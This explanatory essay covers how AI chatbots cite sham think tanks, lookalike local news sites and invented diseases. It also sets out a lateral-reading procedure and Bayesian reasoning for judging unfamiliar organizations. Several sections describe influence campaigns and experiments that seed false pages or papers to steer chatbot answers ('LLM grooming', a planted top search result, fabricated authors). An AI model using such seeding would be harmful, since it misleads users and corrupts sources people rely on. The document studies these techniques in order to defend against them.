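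OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements". People can do that only if they know what they are judging. ChatGPT could have helped, even without identifying the Beacon's owner, by telling the reader that every story on the site was about one candidate, which was clear from the site.

A site can also gain this influence by imitating a voter guide. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, which one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, builds with AI to influence chatbots' answers. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of election answers and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first used established guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A chatbot that chooses good sources in one test may therefore choose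 worse ones soon afterwards, because the web it searches has changed.

### Falsehoods that chatbots usually caught

A test earlier the same year had much more favorable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard. They collected the answers in mid-July 2026 and published them in August. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

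NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, analyzed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

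To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This standard is generous to search engines, because one good link is enough to pass even if the reader never clicks on it. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, but Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

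The researchers credited some answers for noticing who was behind a claim. Asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Other answers mistook an imitation for the original. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, where many readers would miss it.

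NewsGuard has the same stake here as in its election audit, although this result was less alarming and NPR coded the answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair, since few people ask about a petition in Taiwan. NewsGuard could supply only stories it had already investigated, which is a bigger limitation for the present question.

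### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A chatbot asked about the monastery can find reports on the shelling and articles that trace the false version to Russian outlets. Others have already judged the source, and the chatbot mainly needs to find their work. Nobody had done this for the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site was five weeks old when NPR asked its questions, and it covered a race that few outlets follow closely. There may also have been nothing in it to rebut, since McCann may well have had the most detailed plan on affordability.

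The tests also measured different things, since NPR's summer test scored the answers' conclusions and the election audits counted links. A chatbot can reach the right conclusion while citing a bad source, or cite a lookalike site for a true claim. In the summer test, the chatbots usually rejected the false stories, but the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at roughly the same rate as search engines did. The three-quarters and 48.2 percent figures therefore don't contradict each other, and neither predicts how chatbots will handle an obscure institute.

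Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a *data void*. Search engines still return results for such a topic, so anyone who publishes on it has little competition. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers.

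New claims can fall into a void even when they are about well-known people. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video. It had ties to Russia, like the stories that chatbots had mostly rejected in July. A likely reason for the different result is that fact-checkers had had less time.

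### A disease from a university that does not exist

An invented word is an almost perfect data void because nobody else has used it. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition, bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She posted two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about it. The lead author and his employer, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, did not exist. The acknowledgments thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and the text stated that the paper was made up.

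*Nature* reported the case in April 2026, in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. In the spring of 2024, Copilot described bixonimania, the fake disease, as a relatively rare condition. Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised users to see an eye doctor. Perplexity gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

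This is the closest documented case to the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards, but it doesn't show that the university's name persuaded anyone, because Osmanovic Thunström did not post a second version without it. Systems that missed a statement that the paper was invented probably didn't examine the author's affiliation either. They seem to have found a medical-sounding text that matched the question and nothing that contradicted it.

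Human researchers made the same mistake. A paper by researchers in India, published in the medical journal *Cureus*, cited one of the preprints as a genuine source. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. Until then, a chatbot that looked beyond the preprints for support could have found that support in a peer-reviewed journal.

When *Nature* asked about the condition again that month, ChatGPT said in one answer that the term was probably made up and in another that it was a proposed diagnosis. Chatbots that can search should do better now, because a search for the word leads to articles about the hoax. That improvement would be little evidence of how they would treat the next invented disease, because there would not yet be articles exposing it.

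### Seeding or scarcity

Osmanovic Thunström planted false information on a topic that had no other sources. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether the planting or the lack of other sources matters more in the case of the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. That March, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots' output more than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument about state propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media. Others call this targeting of chatbots "LLM grooming".

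Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), however, found little evidence of successful grooming in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They collected 416 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often while noting that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers attributed these references to data voids because they mostly appeared where better sources were scarce.

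Much of the gap between a third and 5 percent probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted the chatbot to write disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues used only 13 prompts, and a different 13 might have produced quite different rates. Neither study shows how often ordinary users encounter the network.

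Both explanations can apply to the same case. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated news report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and used an AI-generated version of Grosu's voice. Euronews (2025) reports that six of the chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. Somebody had planted the claim deliberately, but the chatbots were probably also more likely to repeat it because few reliable outlets write in English about what Moldovan politicians say, so it met fewer corrections than a similar report about a US senator would have.

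Whether false material gets in through training or through search matters because blocking a few sites from search will not remove propaganda that a model learned in training. In the 2026 election cases, the material probably came through search, since ChatGPT was citing the Kalamazoo Beacon within six weeks of the site's creation, too soon for training to be a plausible route. In such cases a company can act quickly, as Google seems to have done, and the model's answer can include the fact that the only source found on a candidate was a new site with no named owner.

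### Real events that chatbots called fake

Chatbots also make the opposite error of dismissing something genuine, for example because it is newer than their training data. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *WIRED* asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened. Gemini and Claude looked it up and answered correctly. The question has the same form as the one about why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and ChatGPT rejected the premise both times. It was wrong only about Venezuela, but it could not have distinguished the true premise from the false one by the wording of the questions.

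*TechCrunch* described a milder case in November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, could not convince Google's new Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, the model accused him of trying to trick it with fakes. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the date and apologized. Without search, it had assumed that nothing later than its training data could be real, so it dismissed each new piece of evidence as fake.

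Both cases concern events and dates. Well-documented cases of a chatbot dismissing a genuine new agency, council or initiative are hard to find, and there are few records of this kind of error in general. That is weak evidence that the error is rare, because hardly anyone is looking for it. When a chatbot cites a lookalike site, an auditor can count the link, but if it tells someone that a small patients' charity is probably not real, the charity is unlikely to find out.

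The audits also can't detect whether a chatbot wrongly rejects true claims. All 15 stories in the NPR and NewsGuard test were false, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have scored 100 percent. Counting links to lookalike sites has a similar weakness, because a chatbot that declines to answer cites nothing. In October, Gemini declined to answer seven questions, which kept it from citing the network.

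NewsGuard (2025) reported in August that chatbots had repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers, up from 18 percent a year before. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, so the share of correct debunks also rose, from 51 percent to 65 percent. Whether the chatbots had become better or worse depends on how bad a refusal is for the person who asked.

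## Checking an organization by looking at what others say about it

A chatbot that declines to answer avoids citing a sham organization, but it doesn't inform the parent with the gas stove. It could instead find out who runs the institute. The best-known account of how to do that comes from a study of professional fact-checkers.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students think aloud as they evaluated live websites. Participants could leave a site and search elsewhere. In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two American organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and has an estimated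 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee. The College's page had an official-looking logo, a .org address, an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's byline.

Another task used an article from minimumwage.com against raising the minimum wage. The site's "About" page names its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organization. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither of their websites mentions the firm.

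| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for judging the Academy, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |

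The times exclude the two historians and nine students who never left the page. The last row includes people who found the firm only after a hint that someone else was paying for the site.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while half the historians wavered and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College. Historians learn to ask who wrote a document and why, but most of the historians in this study looked for the answer on the page itself, and seven of the ten commented on the College's references.

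The fact-checkers barely read the page. One spent six seconds on the minimum-wage article before opening the "About" page, where she found the institute's description of itself useless. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results, and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations, which called the institute a front group. After a little over two minutes, she had followed the entry's citation to a radio story in which a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute and finding that it had no employees of its own.

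In an interview with Education Week (2021), Wineburg explained that intelligent people think they can judge a site by looking at it. A language model can make the same mistake because it can read a forty-page report in seconds and write a fluent assessment of its methods without learning who paid for the report.

In *Amer Coll Peds criticism of Stanford study* (2023), the College objected that the fact-checkers had often looked up what others online said about it before reading its whole statement. The objection has some merit, because lateral reading shows who is speaking but not whether the statement is true, and someone who meets an organization's critics first may read everything it writes in the worst light. But the task was to judge how far each site could be trusted as a source, and the College's identity matters a great deal for that. A bigger limitation of the study is that reporters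 had already investigated both the College and the Employment Policies Institute, so it doesn't show how fact-checkers would do with an organization that nobody has written about.

### Lessons, SIFT and Google's raters

Few people check sources this way without training. Breakstone and colleagues (2021) asked 3,446 American high school students to do six tasks using a live internet connection. When the students investigated a website that claimed to publish factual reports on climate science, 96 percent never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry.

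The research group behind these studies, now the Digital Inquiry Group, also tested whether schools can teach lateral reading. In a field study across one urban school district, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) compared 271 students who had six 50-minute lessons with 228 students in ordinary government classes. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the gain.

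Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, condensed the fact-checkers' habits into four moves that he calls SIFT:

- Stop before reading on or sharing.
- Investigate the source.
- Find better coverage.
- Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context.

Looking for better coverage of the topic can make the other checks unnecessary. If several good reviews of the evidence answer the parent's question about gas stoves and asthma, the model may not need to know who runs the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards.

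Google asks for similar work from the contractors who rate its search results. Their ratings help the company evaluate changes to its search engine but don't directly change any page's ranking. The *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* tell raters to research a website's reputation in independent sources, and to believe those sources over the site when the two disagree. Raters find these sources by searching for the name and excluding the site's own pages, as in "ibm -site:ibm.com". The guidelines also say that raters will often find little about a small organization, and that this is neither a good sign nor a bad one. A model that treats a lack of coverage as a bad sign will dismiss legitimate new organizations, such as a patients' charity in its second year.

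### A procedure for a model that can search

A model can run many searches in the time a person needs for one, but it usually can't call a professor to ask whether she works for an organization. If it has already looked for better coverage and the answer still depends on the organization, it can work through these steps in order.

1. Fix the exact name and rule out near-namesakes. The Employment Policies Institute shares its initials with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports higher minimum wages. A model that confuses them will give each one the other's record. The web address, the city and the founding year help to separate them. This step establishes which body is in question and nothing about its quality. A name close to a famous one is a reason for care but doesn't prove imposture, because bodies that split often keep similar names.

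2. Search for the name in quotation marks, excluding the body's own site, and add words such as "funding" or "who is behind". One of the historians typed "minimum wage.com" without quotation marks and got a full page of results from the organization she was investigating. Sister sites and copies of press releases need excluding too. A good independent profile can settle most of the questions at once. An empty result shows only that little has been written in the languages searched, so a body based in Tel Aviv calls for a search in Hebrew.

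3. Confirm that the body legally exists, using the register that fits what it claims to be. An entry shows that somebody filed the forms and often who the officers are. It can't show independence, since a front group can register as easily as anyone else. A missing entry counts against a body only if the law would require one.

4. Confirm the people and partners at their own institutions. A university's staff page can show that a listed expert works in another field, and a partner's site may describe the joint project. Contradictions are strong evidence. Silence is weak, because professors don't list every advisory role and large charities don't list every small partner.

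5. Trace the funding through annual reports, tax returns, grant lists and lobbying registers. This can reveal an interest that the body's own pages leave out. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published more than 100 articles in its first month. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, an American advertising firm runs it and Israel pays for it. Knowing who pays doesn't make an article false, and failing to find out doesn't make the money suspect.

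6. Trace the cited finding to its origin by searching for a distinctive sentence or number. If the institute copied its figure from a university study, the model can read and cite that study, and the institute's standing no longer matters much. Finding the original doesn't make it right, and a genuine new finding will have no earlier source.

7. Stop when further results would not change the answer. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before they reached a conclusion about minimumwage.com. Two sources with separate evidence about who runs a body are usually enough. If a handful of well-chosen searches turns up neither confirmation nor contradiction, that is the finding, and how much to believe the body's claim is then a separate calculation.

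The registers differ in what they contain and in whom they leave out.

| What the body claims to be | Where to check | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| British company | Companies House | Registration is cheap and open to almost anyone |
| Charity in England or Wales | Charity Commission register | Many charities with income under £5,000 need not register |
| US nonprofit | Internal Revenue Service search and annual tax returns | Public returns usually omit donors' names |
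| Intergovernmental organization | The founding treaty | Many bodies called "international" have no treaty and claim none |
| Government agency | The law that created it, or an official directory | A new agency may not be in the directory yet |
| University institute | The university's own site | Small groups may have only a line on a department page |
| Agent of a foreign government in the US | Justice Department register of foreign agents | An agent that hides its client won't be there |

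A model can partly fill the gap in US nonprofit returns by searching the returns of likely funders for the institute's name, because private foundations must list the grants they make.

Without search, a model can do much less. It may still recognize an established body or warn the user that another organization has nearly the same name. It can point out that a report doesn't disclose its funding or that its conclusions go beyond its data, and it can name the register the user should check. If it doesn't recognize the institute, it can tell the parent so and add that it wouldn't recognize most small or recent organizations either, but it has no basis for saying that the institute doesn't exist.

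### The International Burke Institute, step by step

The International Burke Institute, introduced earlier as a sham with a convincing website, is unusually well documented. It presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv with hundreds of experts. According to *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026), the institute's main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index, which ranks nearly 200 countries by their "true sovereignty". The United States ranks first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia.

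On August 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that had been promoting the institute. Since then, a model can find the accusation by searching for the institute's name. July would have been a harder test of the procedure because there was probably no exposé to find then. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) calls the campaign previously unreported.

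The institute would have been somewhat hard to search for by name, because it has also called itself the "Burke International Institute", in a statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes, and a US company that trains market researchers is called the Burke Institute. A search that excluded the institute's own site could have turned up *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a paper that would have looked mildly reassuring because it presents the index on a genuine preprint server for political scientists.

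The site's age would have given the model little evidence of whether the think tank was genuine. Its owners registered the address in February 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found nothing published there before October 2025 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A genuine new think tank would have a similar history, although it would probably not have recruited hundreds of experts so quickly.

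Checking the people named on the institute's site would have exposed it. Two of the listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. The site credited an article on migration governance to Kate Howell, supposedly of the Migration Policy Institute. A search for her name would have shown that the photograph was of a professor of food science in Australia.

Tracing the articles would have worked too. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. For example, the institute credited an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at Nottingham, but it was written by Yunas Samad of Bradford University, and the original is on Cambridge University Press's site.

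So in July a model could have established that the institute did not exist as described, even though nobody had yet written about it. In a data void, a model can't learn an organization's reputation, but a sham organization that relies on other people's standing makes many claims about them, which the model can check against their own pages. The patients' charity also makes such claims, about its trustees or the hospital it works with, and these will usually be true.

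Some of the evidence emerged only because someone asked the people and organizations the institute had named. Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, learned from Šlerka's newsroom that the institute had listed him. Brandt reports that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations were on the list and had never heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied being its partner. She also noted in early September that the site named no founder or leader. A model would be wrong to repeat that today, because a newly appointed director signed a statement on October 29, according to *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026), a report by CRC, a group that studies influence operations.

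The institute rejects the accusations. It told critics that it publishes original research and also maintains an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". It added that citations of its index by third parties are not evidence of cooperation or funding. The library could explain why so many articles were copies, but not why they carried the wrong names, and Brandt points out that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial. One of the errors may have been careless, since a real author of the migration article is Kate *Hooper*, and the site changed the credit to her after OpenAI's report. Even so, the site had credited a policy analyst's work to a food scientist and invented an affiliation to match, so it is not a reliable source.

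It took longer to establish who was behind the institute. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but wrote that it could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were connected. A careful answer in August would therefore have stated firmly that the institute misrepresented itself and attributed the claim of a Russian connection to OpenAI.

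By November the evidence was stronger. CRC and three newsrooms tied the institute to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, partly through leaked documents. ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian summary of this reporting, puts the planned budget at about $80,000 for the first six months, plus about 3 million rubles a month for content, opinion leaders and accommodation. One journalist who had spread the institute's material said she took cash for it, then tried to retract that statement. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, by Lyndell and Aronov (2026), places the institute among other fake "expert centers" in Israel. The four organizations timed their reports to appear together, so a model shouldn't count them as four independent confirmations.

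Within hours, hackers had replaced the institute's website with a parody. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) describes joke advertisements where the country rankings had been. The institute had restored the site by November 2. A model that fetched the page while the parody was up would have read the hackers' content instead of the institute's, which is one reason to record when it retrieved a page.

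### Independent sources that are not independent

Lateral reading relies on pages outside an organization's site being written by people with their own knowledge of it. Šlerka found that the Burke index had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. A search would show each of these as a mention by someone else, although the writer may only have copied a ranking. If a later report cites a newspaper that did this, the index has two respectable sources but still no evidence behind it.

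To guard against this circular citation, a model has to check what information each mention adds. An article whose author interviewed the staff or recalculated the index is evidence about the institute, while one that reports Russia's fourth place and links to the institute's website only repeats its claim. Models respond strongly to repeated text, as the experiments with duplicated tables showed, so it helps to group mentions by the source of their information before weighing them.

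Scholarly indexes are open to the same abuse. Brandt reports that, according to Meta, the operators behind the Burke campaign tried to place fabricated papers with fictitious authors on real research-hosting platforms. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found many such authors by relying on the tendency of language models to reuse the same few names when they invent an expert. Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of their requests for a single expert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "Aris Thorne" in 93 percent.

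Brzozowski and Chung then looked for invented authors in Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives every upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry. They searched for two journal titles that had appeared alongside the invented names and found 1,655 records for papers in journals that do not exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for her name. The uploaders had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite, the agency that registers the DOIs, had received 99 percent of the records in March and April 2026.

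As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these records. But the DOIs are real, so any index that collects DataCite's data could pick them up. A few other papers by invented authors had already appeared on Semantic Scholar and ResearchGate, a networking site for academics. One ResearchGate profile, verified through a university email address, lists 35 papers with no citations, in fields as far apart as oil refining and medical imaging.

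A DOI shows that somebody registered a record, not that a journal reviewed the paper. A model can look up the journal in Crossref, the main register of scholarly publications, and check whether the author works for their stated employer. It can also compare the claimed date with DataCite's, though a gap isn't proof of fraud, because a small charity uploading its old reports this year would produce one too. A model shouldn't reject a paper just because its author is called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, since Brzozowski and Chung note that real people have those names. The sign of an invented author is that nobody of that name works in the stated field at the stated institution.

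### One planted result

The procedure also depends on what the search engine returns. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured what happens when one of the results is a planted false article. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions that models could not answer from memory. Six OpenAI models could search these websites and read an unlimited number of articles. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the search results and left everything else unchanged.

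| Model | Correct answers, normal search | Correct answers, one planted article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one example, the models had to find the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four independent articles give $2.5 million. A planted article, from a site called AI Policy Watch, gives $8.7 million and cites an unpublished "Whitfield–Sato Compliance Review" that no other article mentions. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

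The models hardly reacted to the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls with the planted article and 6.5 without it. Every model already had a warning that some sources were unreliable and instructions to cross-reference where possible, so a general reminder is not enough.

People using the same search tool answered 98 percent of a sample of 50 questions correctly in the normal condition and 93 percent with the planted article. The sample is small and comes from one world, but it shows that the evidence could be found. The near-zero scores for o4-mini call for caution, because it is usually not far behind o3 and something in the setup other than source judgment may have caused them. All six models are old, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

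A check on an organization faces a similar danger, although the experiment planted claims about laws and statistics and did not test questions about who ran the websites. The owners of a front group could publish a page titled "Who funds the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards?" on a separate site, and it might well rank first because few other pages would match the question. A model can reduce the risk by searching in several ways and going directly to registers and staff pages, regardless of where they rank in the search results. It should also not accept a figure that appears in only one of the sources it has read when several others disagree.

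### Tools that automate the method

Zhang and Pradeep (2023) built *ReadProbe*, which they believed was the first tool for lateral reading with language models. A user pastes in a text, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 writes five questions that the text raises but does not answer. The tool searches Bing for each question and retrieves the top three results. In the version designed for ChatGPT's short context window, it splits the pages into 256-word pieces and keeps the two from each page that best match the question. The model then writes an answer of up to 100 words with citations.

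ReadProbe solves a problem that stopped several of the historians, who wanted to search but didn't know how to phrase a query. It would work poorly for checking an organization that controls its own coverage. It doesn't exclude the original site from the results, and its instructions tell the model to cite every document at least once, so a planted page among the top three would probably end up in the answer. Users in a small pilot liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep acknowledge that only a larger study with a control group could show whether it helps people judge sources. Writing good questions and finding documents that answer them later became tasks at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems.

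In 2025 Caulfield published long sets of instructions that turn a general chatbot with search into a fact-checking assistant, first for Claude and then for ChatGPT under the name Deep Background. The instructions tell the model to separate what it has verified from what it hasn't, trace claims to their sources, and set out the evidence in tables that a reader can check. He also advises people to treat the first reply as a draft, open its links, and ask the model to look again for evidence on the other side.

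He supports this mostly with worked examples, in which a second or third request often corrects a mistake in the first answer. These examples are encouraging, but the person asking usually has some idea of what a better answer would look like. The parent with the gas stove does not, so the model would have to start the second search itself. Shah and Ozgur gave their models only a short reminder to cross-reference, so it is still unclear whether instructions as detailed as Caulfield's would have protected the models from the planted article.

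## Weighing the organization's claim and reporting it

A model can search well and still find nothing. Suppose it has looked up the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards and found only the institute's own pages. To work out how suspicious that should make it, the model can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, where a 10 percent chance becomes odds of 1 to 9:

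*odds of a sham after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the organization is a sham, divided by the chance of seeing it if the organization is genuine.

### What a fruitless search is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 10 percent of the unfamiliar institutes a model encounters are shams (the base rate), and that a search finds no independent coverage for 80 percent of shams and 30 percent of genuine but obscure institutes. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.7. If a search finds no coverage, the odds that the institute is a sham rise from 0.11 to about 0.30, which is a probability of only about 23 percent.

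An unfamiliar institute can be genuine even when a search finds nothing about it. If 1,000 unfamiliar institutes include 100 shams and 900 genuine ones, and a search finds nothing about 80 of the shams and 270 of the genuine ones, a model that called all 350 fake would be wrong about 270 of them.

Now suppose that researchers on the institute's staff list deny any involvement. The model might read this on a university's website or hear it from a user who wrote to them. Such a denial is far stronger evidence of a sham than obscurity is. If it is 50 times more likely when the institute is a sham than when it is genuine, the odds of a sham rise to about 15 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent.

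The result also depends on the base rate.

| Base rate of shams | After a fruitless search | After a denial as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 57% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 99% |

The right base rate for shams depends on how the model found the organization. Few of the charities that a hospital links to are shams. The share is probably much higher among sites that rank first for a question nobody else has answered, because people plant shams there. Front groups need a separate estimate because they do exist, often have real staff and may have plenty of coverage.

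Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the findings are independent among genuine bodies and among shams. A genuine body with no coverage must be no more likely than other genuine bodies to have its staff deny involvement, and the same must hold among shams. This assumption seems roughly right here but is often wrong. Suppose the model also finds no mention of the institute's director anywhere else. If it treats this as a second finding with a ratio of 2.7, the probability of a sham rises to 44 percent. But a genuine institute that opened last spring would turn up in neither search because it is new. If the lack of coverage guarantees that the search for the director will also find nothing, the probability should stay at 23 percent.

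### When another check is worth its cost

Checks take time and money. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that rely on stored facts, works out when a check is worthwhile by comparing the loss from acting on a false premise with the loss from not acting. It shows that a check is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result.

The same reasoning applies to the institute at the 23 percent stage, again with invented numbers. The model can rely on the report or leave it out. Leaving it out makes the answer less complete, which counts as a loss of one unit. Relying on it loses nothing if the institute is genuine. If the institute is a sham, the loss is larger and depends on the stakes. The model could compare the staff list with university websites, which would reveal a contradiction for half of all shams and 1 percent of genuine bodies.

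| Loss from relying on a sham | Without the check | If the check finds no contradiction | If it finds one | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Rely | Rely | Rely | 0 |
| 2 units | Rely | Rely | Leave out | 0.11 |
| 5 units | Leave out | Rely | Leave out | 0.31 |
| 10 units | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | 0 |

The check is useless at the lowest and highest stakes. Half of shams pass it, so an organization that passes still has a 13 percent chance of being a sham, which is too high when a mistake loses 10 units. At high stakes the model should look for something that is hard for a sham to produce, such as a page on a partner's own site describing their joint work. If 60 percent of genuine bodies have such a page and only 2 percent of shams do, finding one cuts the chance of a sham to about 1 percent. Looking for the page is worth 0.42 units at the highest stakes in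 the table.

The stakes depend on the user. A student collecting examples of reports on gas stoves risks little compared with a parent deciding whether to replace one. A model that can't tell how much is at stake may do better to ask, and *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same decision theory to when an agent should ask its user a question. Models may need help with this reasoning. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that they struggle to weigh the downsides of exploring in realistic tasks, although even small models can manage a simple guessing game.

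Reading one more page can make a model's answer worse if the model gives bad pages too much weight. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) restates the classic result that information that takes no effort to get can't hurt someone deciding alone, because they can always ignore it. But the models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment did not ignore the planted article, and their accuracy collapsed.

### From the organization to its claim

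Even if the language model knew exactly what the institute was, it would still have to decide whether gas stoves make asthma worse. A simple model of a partly reliable witness connects the two questions. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either fully reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomizer whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. The listener doesn't know which. Their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* applies the idea to witnesses.

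The calculation needs three numbers. The claim's probability before the report is *h*, the chance that the source is reliable is *r*, and the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway is *a*. After the report, the probability of the claim is:

*h(r + (1 − r)a) ÷ (hr + (1 − r)a)*

After the fruitless search, the institute has a 77 percent chance of being genuine. Suppose that 65 percent of genuine institutes are reliable on a question like this one and that sham institutes never are. Then *r*, the probability that this institute is reliable on the question, is about 0.5. If the claim had a 50 percent chance of being true beforehand, and an unreliable institute would make it half the time whether or not it was true, the report raises that chance to 75 percent.

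Once the staff have denied involvement, *r* falls to about 0.04 and the claim's probability falls to 52 percent, almost where it started. Discovering that an organization is a sham removes the support its report seemed to give the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Copying sound research is an easy way for a sham to look credible, and some of the articles that the Burke institute copied were presumably good.

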